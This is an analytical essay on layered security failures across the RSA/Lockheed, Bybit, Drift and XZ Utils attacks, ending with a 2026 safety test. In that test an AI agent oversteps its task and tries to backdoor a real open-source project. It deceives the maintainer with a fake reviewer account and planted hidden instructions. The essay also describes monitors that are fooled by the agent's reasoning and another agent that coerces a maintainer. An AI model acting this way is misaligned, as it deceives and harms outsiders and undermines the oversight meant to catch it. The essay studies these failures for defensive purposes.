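RSA shared further details only with customers who signed non-disclosure agreements, and eight months later it still had not confirmed exactly what the intruders had taken, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Breach*. Coviello defended the secrecy by comparing the theft to a software flaw, which a company may prefer to fix quietly. Secrecy could keep the weakness from criminals who had not yet heard about it, but it was much less useful against the thieves, who already knew what they had. It also left customers guessing as they decided how far to trust their tokens.

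### The attack on Lockheed Martin

On 21 May 2011 Lockheed's security team detected an attack that Lockheed Martin (2011) called "significant and tenacious". The company said it had noticed the attack "almost immediately" and that no customer, programme or employee personal data was compromised. Stopping the attack disrupted employees' access to the network, which the company was still restoring a week later.

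Lockheed told reporters that the RSA theft was "a direct contributing factor" in the attack. The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* (2011) also cites a New York Times report, attributed to government and industry officials, that the intruders combined the stolen data with other techniques to work out a contractor's coded password. In June, RSA confirmed that the attackers had used its stolen information, and it offered some customers new tokens.

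Curry disputes how important the theft was. According to Malicious Life, intruders attacked RSA again about five weeks after the first attack, and in October 2011 RSA concluded that they had probably come back for the key needed to decrypt the stolen file. If so, they didn't have the key in March, and Curry calls the original breach "probably a non-event". But his account doesn't explain how the stolen information could have helped against Lockheed. In early 2012, RSA's chief executive, Tom Heiser, was still telling reporters that the stolen secrets had helped make the Lockheed breach possible. Heiser had good reason to deny this, so his statement seems more credible than Curry's recollection, though neither proves which secrets the intruders could read.

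*How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (Dark Reading, 2013) gives a fuller account of Lockheed's defence, from its director of cybersecurity, Steve Adegbite. An intruder logged in with a business partner's valid credentials, including the SecurID token. "We almost missed it," Adegbite said. The security team at first took the intruder for someone new in the department. But the intruder set off many alarms by seeking data unrelated to the partner's work and trying to extract it in stages. Another layer of defence denied even properly logged-in users access to information they had no valid reason to see.

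That is a good example of layers that don't share a weakness. The stolen secrets helped the intruder pass the identity check but not imitate the partner's usual behaviour. Checks on identity and behaviour fail for different reasons, much like the pairs of methods with negative covariance in Littlewood and Miller's model. An intruder who had studied the partner's job and stolen only files the partner normally used might have got further.

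It is unclear how much of this account an outsider can believe. Adegbite dated the intrusion only to "around May or early June 2011" and mentioned at least one other attempted attack at about that time, so this may not be the attack of 21 May. "Almost immediately" and "We almost missed it" are also hard to reconcile if both describe the same event.

The Department of Homeland Security said that Lockheed had stopped the attack before critical data was lost, according to Cutter and Baldor (2011) in *Lockheed attack highlights rise in cyber espionage*. But the department was still working with the company to find out how far the attack had spread, and neither Lockheed nor the government released specifics, as the Associated Press (2011) reported. Coviello told Congress that the follow-on attack had failed, but his evidence was that the victim had "reported" this. SC Magazine's *RSA confirms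 Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach* noted that outside experts remained sceptical. It is well supported that the attack happened and that RSA's data played a part, but the claim that nothing was lost rests mainly on the word of Lockheed, a defence contractor with a strong interest in saying so.

### The kill chain

Lockheed credited its success to a method it called the kill chain. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin wrote at Lockheed before the attack, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The intruders research a target, prepare a malicious file, deliver it, get it to run, install a program that keeps them inside, take remote control, and finally carry out their goal, usually copying data. They must complete every stage, so a defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them.

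Hutchins and colleagues conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage, contrary to the familiar saying that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. Chandra McMahon, then Lockheed's chief information security officer, made the same point in 2011, saying that the attacker "has to be correct every step of the way" (quoted in IAPP's *In-depth on Incident Response*, 2011).

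The strongest evidence in the paper is a set of three attacks on Lockheed in March 2009. On 3 March the security team caught an email about an aerospace conference, sent to five people, with an attachment that exploited a flaw Adobe had not yet fixed. The next day the team blocked a second email from the same email address. A third email, on 23 March, had a new sender and a new subject ("Celebrities Without Makeup"), and it exploited a zero-day flaw in PowerPoint. Lockheed stopped this one too because the intruders had reused a network address and a hidden program from the earlier attempts.

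A zero-day defeats one layer of defense, so an intruder who reuses everything else from earlier attacks can still get caught. This result is valuable, but it comes from Lockheed employees describing a success they chose. They don't report how many intrusions their method missed, which would be difficult for anyone to count.

The argument is another application of the product rule. Suppose the defender has a 30% chance of stopping the intruder at each of the seven stages, and these chances are independent. The intruder then gets through all seven with probability 0.7⁷, or about 8%, so the defender stops about 92% of attempts even though each layer is rather weak.

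Repeated attempts weaken this protection too, because breaking one link stops only one attempt and the intruder can try again. Ten unnoticed attempts give the intruder about a 58% chance of at least one success.

Suppose instead that the defender notices each failed attempt with probability d and, having noticed, shuts the intruder out for good. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the intruder ever succeeds is

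p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 8%, the intruder's eventual chance of success is about 15% if defenders notice half the failed attempts. It rises to about 47% if they notice only a tenth, even though the blocking layers are equally good in both cases.

Hutchins and colleagues list ways to detect an intruder separately from ways to block one. They also tell analysts to study attacks that failed, because a blocked email may contain a new program that the intruders will deliver some other way next time. A filter that silently moves such an email to a junk folder blocks it but doesn't alert the analysts. Their table of defences lists "Vigilant user" as the way to detect a malicious delivery, so at that stage the method depended on the kind of human attention that failed at RSA.

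Their approach also depends on intruders repeating themselves. They argue that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep attacks affordable. AI that writes new tools cheaply may weaken that argument, though an intruder with entirely new software may still want the same data.

Stolen credentials let an intruder skip stages, and the defender loses the chance to stop the intruder at each one skipped. Someone who can log in as a business partner doesn't need to get a malicious file past the mail filter or exploit a software flaw on Lockheed's machines. If only the last two of the seven stages remain, the intruder in the example above gets through 49% of the time instead of 8%. In Adegbite's account, Lockheed caught the intruder late, inside the network and already trying to take data. Adegbite used the opposite slogan, warning that an attacker "only has one time to be right" to get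 information out.

RSA also caught its intruders while they were taking data, but its outbound control failed, and the employee stopped the transfer after about half of the file had left. At Lockheed, if its account is right, the alarms and access controls worked before anything left. Counting the stages of an attack cannot make up for a late response at the last stage.

Unlike RSA, Lockheed also had a warning. RSA announced the theft nine weeks before the attack of 21 May, which gave Lockheed enough time to add passwords and treat valid tokens with more suspicion. The employee who shut down production at RSA may have helped protect Lockheed's secrets, although the shutdown came too late to save all of RSA's.

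## The 2025 Bybit theft, in which every approver saw the same false screen

Lockheed's alarms and login check used different information, so an intruder who beat one still set off the other. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit had several people approve each large transfer, but they all relied on the same web page. In February 2025 thieves altered that page, and the approvers unknowingly signed away about $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation the bureau calls TraderTraitor.

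### What each layer was meant to stop

Bybit runs a cryptocurrency exchange from Dubai and oversaw as much as $20 billion in customer deposits, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. Anyone who holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency account can spend what is in it, and no bank can reverse the payment. Exchanges therefore keep the money they need for daily withdrawals in a "hot wallet", which is connected to the internet, and most of the rest in a "cold wallet", whose keys stay offline. An intruder who breaks into the company's network can't copy offline keys the way RSA's intruders copied its token secrets.

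A cold wallet does not stop a dishonest or careless person who holds a key, so Bybit's required signatures from at least three people, each with a separate key. This extended two-person control to a third person, and nobody could move the money with only one key, whether the key was their own or stolen. One of the approvers was Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou.

The approvers signed with hardware wallets, small devices that store a key and sign requests without revealing it. A thief who takes over an approver's laptop can't copy the key. Many of these devices also have a screen where the owner can, in principle, check a request before signing it.

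Bybit used free software from a supplier called Safe to propose transfers and collect the signatures. An approver opened Safe's web page, read the proposed transfer, and signed it on the device. The approvers' judgement depended on this page, even though it looked like an ordinary office tool.

### From one laptop to three screens

The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes preliminary findings from Safe's investigation with the security consultancy Mandiant. On 4 February intruders took over the laptop of a Safe developer, one of very few employees with a high level of access. The developer had downloaded a programming project, probably because somebody had deceived them into it. The deception is unconfirmed because the intruders later deleted their software and the record of their commands.

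heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* explains that Safe's cloud systems required a second proof of identity every 12 hours, but the intruders took over sessions that the developer had already opened. They also kept to the developer's working hours. They were more careful than the intruder at Lockheed, and nobody seems to have noticed them for over two weeks.

They then altered the web page. Richardson (2025) reports in *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet* that Verichains, one of two security firms that investigated for Bybit, dated the change to 19 February. heise online reported that the intruders inserted their code two days earlier. The page kept working normally for Safe's other customers, so they had no reason to complain.

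Safe also used a form of two-person control, in which colleagues had to check changes to the product. When users on X asked how the intruders had got past this check, Safe's chief product officer, Rahul Rumalla, said only that they had cleverly worked around the company's precautions. A likely explanation is that the colleagues reviewed Safe's source code, while the intruders changed the copy that Safe's cloud storage delivered to customers. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that Sygnia, the other firm working for Bybit, traced the altered page to that storage.

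On 21 February Zhou, at home in Singapore, and two other executives had to approve a routine transfer from the cold wallet to a hot one. The page showed them that transfer, but their devices received a different request, which would give the thieves control of the whole cold wallet. All three signed it. Fortune (2025) reported that the intruders restored the original page two minutes after the theft. Sygnia later found the altered page in the saved browser files of all three signers. Zhou learned of the theft about half an hour after signing, when Bybit's chief financial officer phoned to say that all the ether, the currency in the wallet, was gone.

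### What the devices showed

The devices had received the true request, so they could have served as a second source of information. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), from the security company NCC Group, describes two possibilities for what they displayed. Some devices would have asked the owner to approve the request without showing its contents, which the industry calls blind signing. Better ones would have shown the contents, but with the important part as a long string of characters that no person can read.

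The genuine and false requests would have looked much alike, except for one field that marked the false request as an unusual kind of operation. But Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of that kind on 14 January, so even an approver who noticed the field might reasonably have approved the request.

Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. This is accurate but slightly harsh, since reading those details would have taken a specialist. That specialist would also have had to be willing to read them for every routine transfer, and people who approve many harmless requests tend to stop looking.

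Bybit also had a program that inspected suspicious withdrawals, which it called its AI Risk Engine, but it did not stop the theft. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems look for odd patterns, and that a transaction can seem normal when the attacker has gained privileged access by deception. *The Bybit Incident* (Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that Check Point's own system, which monitors the public record of transactions, flagged this one as a critical attack in real time. Check Point sells security products and so has an interest in reporting this, but the claim is plausible because its system read the actual transaction, not Safe's page. The alert came too late to help because the transaction had already gone through.

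### Three approvals with one source of information

By the product rule, three approvers who each miss 10% of false requests and fail independently would together miss only one in a thousand. But if they all judge only by the same web page, they will all accept the false requests that look ordinary on it. Together they then miss about 10%, the same as one approver alone, and adding more approvers would not lower that rate.

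Even 10% is too optimistic when thieves control the page, because they can make every false request look ordinary. An approver who relies on the page will then miss nearly all of them.

Some approvers will also look at their devices. If each has an independent 20% chance of catching the false request that way, all three miss it with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. Adding a fourth approver lowers this only to 41%. Giving one of the three a readable display that doesn't depend on Safe's page helps far more. If that person misses 10% of false requests, the group misses at most 10%, even if the other two catch nothing, because all three have to agree. Giving a second person another separate display would lower that limit to 1%, provided that the two displays and their readers fail independently.

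Approvers need separate sources of information as well as separate keys. Bybit had separate keys, which protect against a stolen key or a crooked colleague but not against a false request that honest people believe. Two employees of an AI company who must both approve the copying of model weights could be deceived in the same way if they read the request on the same dashboard.

People easily overestimate how separate two sources are. If three approvers had phoned each other to compare what they saw, they would have agreed, because they all saw the same false screen. A phone app and a web page are one source if both take their data from the same server. One useful check is to ask what an intruder would have to alter to deceive everyone. At Bybit, it was one web page belonging to another company.

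### The dispute over responsibility

Each company published findings that cleared its own systems. Bybit (2025) said that its investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its infrastructure, and that the attacker had used a Safe developer's stolen credentials to "totally deceive signers". Safe's team agreed that the attack came through a developer's machine, but stressed that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in its source code or its smart contracts, the programs on the blockchain that control the wallets (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025).

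These statements are compatible, because Bybit's computers and Safe's source code may both have been uncompromised even though the page that connected them had been tampered with.

Outsiders disagreed about whether to blame Bybit or Safe. CoinDesk's *Bybit and Safe Custody Are at Odds on Who’s to Blame* cites someone familiar with the matter who said the theft would have been impossible if Bybit had not signed blind. CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports a stricter argument, that a company should always assume a web page like Safe's is compromised. It also reports criticism of Safe for how much access its developers had. Charles Guillemet, an executive at the French company Ledger, said Safe's tool suited hobbyists better than exchanges holding billions. Ledger sells a rival product and made the signing devices on which the false request was hard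 to recognise.

"We should have switched to a better system and moved away from Safe," Zhou conceded, as quoted in heise online's *Biggest theft in history*. According to Andersen's *Safe Wallet releases update on $1.5b Bybit hack, lists new security enhancements*, Bybit had noticed months earlier that Safe did not work with its other security services, which kept Zhou from seeing the full details of what he signed. Bybit's decision to keep using Safe probably mattered more than anything the three executives did on 21 February, because it left them unable to properly check what they were approving.

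There had also been public warnings. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* notes that an earlier theft from the cryptocurrency project Radiant Capital worked the same way. CoinDesk compares the dispute to one in 2024 between another exchange, WazirX, and its supplier Liminal Custody.

Safe's failure made the theft possible, and a company whose web page controls billions of dollars of other people's money should not let one laptop change that page. But Bybit was in a better position to prevent the loss, because a check that didn't depend on Safe would have protected it against this intrusion and most other failures at Safe. Safe replied that verifying transactions is an industry-wide problem that takes more than user education to solve. Safe has an interest in saying this, but NCC Group's reconstruction of the device screens supports it.

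### The remedies and what they cost

Safe rebuilt its systems and replaced all its login credentials. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that its server now rejects a proposed transfer if the signature belongs to a different one. CoinGape reports that Safe also restricted outside access to its transaction service and temporarily switched off direct signing with hardware wallets, so customers had to connect them through another service. These measures make a false page less likely, but an approver who has no other way to check a transfer still depends on the page being accurate.

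"Clear signing", in which the device itself shows the request in readable form, is the remedy that most directly gives approvers separate information. The law firm Mishcon de Reya recommends it in *ByBit largest heist in history spurs security reflections and challenges in laundering* (2025), and explains that blind signing survives because of technical limits and convenience. One technical limit is that a device has to know how to translate each kind of request, and Rivas and colleagues found that the current standard cannot do this when one operation is wrapped inside another, as it was at Bybit. Approvers also have to read the small screen every time, which takes a minute or two per transfer and a good deal of patience.

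Verichains proposed a standalone signing tool that doesn't use the supplier's web page, according to VnExpress' *Bybit CEO*. An exchange would have to maintain and protect that tool. If every approver installs it from the same place, anyone who alters it there can deceive them all again.

NCC Group's analysts proposed a simpler wallet. Bybit needed its wallet to make ordinary transfers, but Safe's general-purpose software could also hand control of it to someone else. If the wallet could only have made transfers, the approvers could not have given away control by mistake, and their devices could have displayed each request in plain terms. A custom wallet costs money to write and check, it can't do anything its designers left out, and a flaw in it could be as expensive as the theft. This still looks like the best of the proposals, because it works even when the approvers are tired or deceived.

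They also suggested an internal service to check each transaction against fixed rules, such as a list of permitted recipients. The service must be able to block transactions. Safe's wallet accepted a transaction from anyone who had the required signatures, and the thieves submitted this one themselves, so a program that only inspected what Bybit sent out would never have checked it. One solution is to make the service a required signer with its own key. It will then sometimes block a legitimate payment to a new recipient, and somebody will want a way to override it.

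A mandatory delay between approval and execution would give people and programs time to notice a mistake. Check Point's alert would have been much more useful with an hour to act on it. But an exchange that has to wait to refill its hot wallet must either keep more money there, where it is easier to steal, or make customers wait during a rush of withdrawals.

These costs are small next to the loss. When Bybit (2026) announced a lawsuit against North Korea, it said that by August 2026 it had recovered about $48.4 million and other companies had frozen about $30.5 million. Together, these sums are about 5% of what the thieves took. Bybit survived because it had reserves and competitors lent it money. One competitor, Bitget, lent about $100 million in ether without asking for interest or collateral.

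### Later thefts

Thieves still use this kind of attack. A banner on the security company Hacken's *Bybit Hack Investigation* attributes 88% of the $764 million lost in the second quarter of 2026 to operational failures. The analytics firm TRM Labs put North Korea's share of losses from cryptocurrency hacks at 64% in 2025 and 76% so far in 2026, according to The Paypers' *Bybit sues North Korea over USD 1.5 billion crypto hack* (2026). These figures don't separate companies that adopted the remedies from those that didn't, so they can't show whether the remedies work.

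The closest thing to a test came on 1 April 2026, when thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a trading platform. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026) reported that industry experts again suspected North Korea. Drift had a five-member Security Council, any two of whom could approve a change to the platform's controls. An early analysis by the security firm BlockSec found that the thieves had used deceptive messages or misleading requests to get two members to sign harmful instructions. The thieves kept the signed instructions until they were ready to use them.

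Requiring two out of five is convenient, because business can go on when three people are on holiday. It is also weaker than it sounds. If each member independently misses a false request 10% of the time, two particular members both miss it 1% of the time. But thieves can approach all five, and the chance that at least two of them miss it is

1 − 0.9⁵ − (5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.081

or about 8%. The extra members add to the danger unless a single refusal stops the request and makes somebody investigate it.

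The public accounts don't establish what the two members saw on their screens, so the Drift theft may not have involved a false page like Bybit's. But in both thefts, people approved requests without knowing what the requests would do. There is no sign that Drift used readable signing or an independent check, so the theft is better evidence that the weakness persists than that those remedies fail. The evidence on delay is a little more specific, though it comes from a less established source. QuiverCrypto's *Drift Protocol Exploit* says that on 26 March Drift switched to an arrangement with no waiting period between approval and execution. Six days later the thieves sent two transactions one second apart and took control of the platform before anyone could cancel them.

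## Pressure on open-source maintainers: XZ Utils in 2024 and an AI agent in 2026

Bybit's thieves had to deceive the approvers only once, but a more patient intruder can wear an approver down or become one. Open-source software is especially exposed to this because anyone can read its code and offer changes. Each project has one or more maintainers, often unpaid, who decide which changes to accept. Large companies run a lot of this software, so their security may depend partly on the judgement of a volunteer they have never heard of. Tampering with a program to reach its users is called a supply-chain attack.

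### A helpful newcomer

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression programs included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin designed its file format, with some help, between 2005 and 2008. He was still maintaining the project in October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending in small improvements. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and records to reconstruct what followed. Tan's early contributions look harmless even in hindsight.

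In April 2022, a "Jigar Kumar" complained on the project's mailing list that Tan's work was waiting too long for approval, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. The next month, a "Dennis Ens" joined in. Collin apologised, said he had too little time, and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar then wrote that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied that he hadn't, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens offered sympathy and suggested he hand the project to someone else.

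The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses behind these complaints appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. They were probably fakes created to push Collin into giving Tan more control. How much they achieved is less clear, because Collin had raised the idea of a bigger role for Tan before the harshest messages arrived. The project was short of help and Tan was providing it, so Collin wasn't being especially gullible.

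Tan could add code directly by the end of 2022 and first published a release in March 2023. On 23 February 2024 Tan added a hidden back door, which went out in a release the next day and in an updated release on 9 March. It would have let the attacker run commands, without logging in, on computers using some widely used versions of Linux.

### The checks that came with the job

Becoming a maintainer helped Tan get past the project's safeguards. As a co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone else's approval, The Intercept (2024) reported. Tan also prepared the packaged releases, which contained part of the back door that was missing from the public source code. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) warned that someone who looked only at the public code would find nothing wrong.

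Maintainers sign releases cryptographically so that users can check where they came from, but signatures did not help here because the attacker clearly had the signing key. Liguori (2024) pointed this out in *Re*, a reply on a security mailing list, on the day the news broke, and advised against trusting even the project's older packages.

Tan had also gained influence over how other people might report problems. Bug reports went to an address that Collin and Tan shared. A free Google service that automatically tests open-source programs sent its findings to Tan, who later switched off part of the testing. Cox notes that this change may have been innocent on its own. When testers at Red Hat, a Linux company, began seeing errors in March 2024, Tan published a supposed fix that drew attention away from the real cause.

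These seemingly separate layers all relied on Tan being honest, so they failed together when Tan was not. Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, told Duo that the attacker was "the person who was legitimately authorized to publish". A check that a release came from the maintainer would therefore have passed.

### Slow logins

Andres Freund found the back door. Freund was a developer of the PostgreSQL database and, as Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* notes, not a security analyst. On a test version of Debian Linux, Freund noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes tracing these problems over several weeks and at first suspecting Debian's own copy of XZ. Freund also considered whether someone had hacked an innocent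 maintainer. Delalande (2024), in *Re*, quotes Freund's judgment that this was less likely because the maintainer had been discussing the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

Freund alerted Debian and other Linux distributors on 28 March, 33 days after the first compromised release. By then the back door was in development and test versions of Debian and Fedora. On the same day, Tan was asking Ubuntu to adopt a compromised release too.

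No safeguard meant to catch a dishonest maintainer helped expose the back door. If it had run a little faster and produced no errors, Freund would have had nothing to investigate. Luck played a part, but so did Freund's decision to investigate a slow login that many people would have ignored, and the open code that let him find the cause. Red Hat's testers had also seen errors, so someone else might eventually have found the back door.

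A second accident worked against the attacker. In late February, as part of a general tidying-up, a developer proposed removing the link through which XZ's code reached the login program. The change was made on 5 March, and the attack would apparently have stopped working once distributors adopted the change. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that this prospect made the attacker hurry. If so, the change may have contributed to the mistakes that Freund noticed.

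### An agent that invented a reviewer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it gave seven models a total of 122 attempts at two practice networks. In each attempt, an agent had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of these attempts, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

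That is nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These proportions are not reliable estimates of the models' natural rates. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because one Mythos 5 agent left account credentials in a public place, and agents in three other runs, including the GPT-5.6 Sol agent, found and used them.

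The most serious run lasted about 34 hours. A Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with its task, and coincidences misled it into deciding that a real open-source program called myNetwork offered a way in. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that one coincidence was an email domain the agent had also seen in the test. The program's developer had no connection to AISI. The agent submitted a change that combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code.

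Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across it. Reuters (2026) reported that Demir had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to help with so he could improve his CV. He posted a warning that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, replaced the code, and claimed the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing. Then "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, said she had reviewed the change herself and found it clean.

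The agent controlled both accounts. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a blog post on the disclosure, reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning. According to the summary, the agent planned to delay the second account's comment so that it would look like independent feedback. The plan nearly worked on Demir, who told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He ran the code in his own sandbox, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then closed the request for security reasons.

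The agent also sent the project's maintainers five file transfers from invented senders. Two carried malicious code, and the agent used the other three to try to persuade the recipient to accept the change. AISI could not determine whether anyone opened them, according to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*.

AISI's staff found out on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They stopped every run within an hour. The agent had already argued with Demir, rewritten its code and brought in its second account, so Demir probably noticed the attack before AISI did.

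Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. AISI said it had never before seen risks around autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting. It found no evidence of resulting harm.

### Why the layers at AISI were missing

AISI had made some of these choices deliberately. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It switched off the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI normally use to block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

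Mistakes by AISI also contributed. In some runs it gave agents on the newer, harder network the prompt for the older one, which led them to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Agents with correct instructions also went beyond their task in other runs, so this explains only part of the behaviour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

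AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The Hacker News reports that a plan to restrict which sites agents could reach had been waiting since April because AISI prioritized building harder practice networks. The delay was what Reason calls a latent condition, a weakness that does no harm until something else goes wrong. The open access, the missing instruction and the missing monitor probably all came from the same assumption, that a model would stick to its task, so AISI lacked all three of those safeguards against a model that didn't.

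Outside experts disagreed about how much to blame the model. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks" (*AI agents went rogue again*). She worries that talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that several companies' models have behaved this way even though the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised the testers, saying, "You just don't test without monitoring."

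### What the agent believed

AISI cautions that it saw a few events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. It was also unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. At one point the agent ruled out a different attack because it would cause real-world harm. Shortly before submitting the malicious change, the agent concluded that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

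AISI researchers later recreated the moment just before the agent submitted its code, in a simulation with no internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the agent's notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when they let it continue the task, it still attacked in all 25 samples, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25.

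Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and it took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found were for carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they lacked the training details to check.

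They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the newer Claude models in 1% or less. Because the models faced the same scenarios, these differences support Hobbhahn's view that the test set-up isn't the whole explanation. The newer Claude models more often suspected that they were being tested, which makes their low figures less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because it usually stated that its surroundings were fake. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model repeated the tactic used on Demir, creating false identities to deceive developers and posting objections from fake accounts.

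Reasoning that leads a model to carry out an attack may also lead a monitor to allow it. A monitor that relies on an agent's written reasoning gets its information from the agent, much as Bybit's three approvers all got theirs from one web page. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately. The two statements concern different incidents, so both may be true. A second monitor could compare the agent's targets with a list of permitted ones, without relying on the agent's account of its actions.

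### Two years against 34 hours

Tan, the XZ attacker, took 28 months to get from a first contribution to a back door. The agent's whole attempt took less than a day and a half, but it skipped the slow part, which was earning trust. Because the agent was a first-time contributor, GitHub held back the project's automatic checks on its code, and the code could not reach users until a maintainer approved it. Tan had spent two years removing that obstacle by becoming one of the reviewers, which is largely why review failed in 2024 and held in 2026.

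Both attacks used extra identities. Four names in the XZ case look false: Tan, Kumar, Ens and a "Hans Jansen" who pressed Debian to adopt the compromised release. More unfamiliar addresses joined Jansen's request. The agent argued with Demir from two accounts and also invented senders for its messages. Most people give more weight to something they hear from three strangers than from one, which is sensible only if the strangers are different people.

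Demir got out of this by running the code and seeing what it did, which the agent's accounts couldn't change by arguing. Collin had no such test, because every change he could have examined in 2022 was fine, and he needed to know what Tan would do in 2024.

Neither attack was discovered by someone whose job was to look for it. Freund was working on something else, and Demir was job-hunting. In its own account, AISI says a human maintainer "caught and refused to approve" the code, but Reuters reported that Demir raised the alarm and the maintainer then agreed with him. The maintainer might have spotted the malware anyway.

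### When attempts become cheap

AISI judges that some of the attempts came close to succeeding, and that they were stopped by "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that could be counted on against a more capable agent. This is mostly right, though technical barriers also helped. GitHub's hold on newcomers hindered the agent. Demir's sandbox mattered too, because the agent briefly gained control inside it while he was testing suspicious code.

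Even modest barriers also seem able to stop a model like Mythos 5, at least until a more capable model finds a way round them. In the simulated scenarios, when Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Newer Claude models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

Maintainers have a big advantage in that they can safely do nothing. A change that nobody reads harms nobody, so an attacker gains little by flooding a project with submissions. The attacker needs approval, which is why both attacks put pressure on the maintainer who had not given it. Rejecting code can be unpleasant too. Anthropic (2026) describes an AI agent that, outside any safety test, published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library, to coerce him into reversing his rejection of its code.

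Suppose maintainers and passers-by together catch 99% of malicious changes. That is excellent protection against one attempt a year, but if agents make a thousand attempts on different projects, about ten will succeed. At Lockheed, noticing one failed attempt helped the defenders stop the next. In open source, the next attempt can come from a new account and target another project, whose maintainer hasn't heard about the first.

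People would also struggle to keep catching 99% of attacks. If ten times as many attacks arrive and hurried reading raises the share that people miss from 1% to 5%, fifty times as many get through. Piergiorgio Ladisa, who researches supply-chain attacks, told Reuters that agents "could dramatically increase the scale" of such attempts. Agents could also copy Tan's strategy of doing useful work for two years. That takes a lot of a human attacker's time, but an agent could do it for hundreds of overworked maintainers at once, who would have good reason to welcome the help.

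AI also makes reviewing easier, as Demir showed by consulting Claude. But the agent in AISI's test had prepared for this by leaving hidden instructions where the maintainer's AI coding assistant might read them. An overloaded maintainer who hands reviewing to an AI agent may be swapping a human weakness for a machine one. An AI reviewer that can only give opinions, not accept changes or run commands, would be safer.

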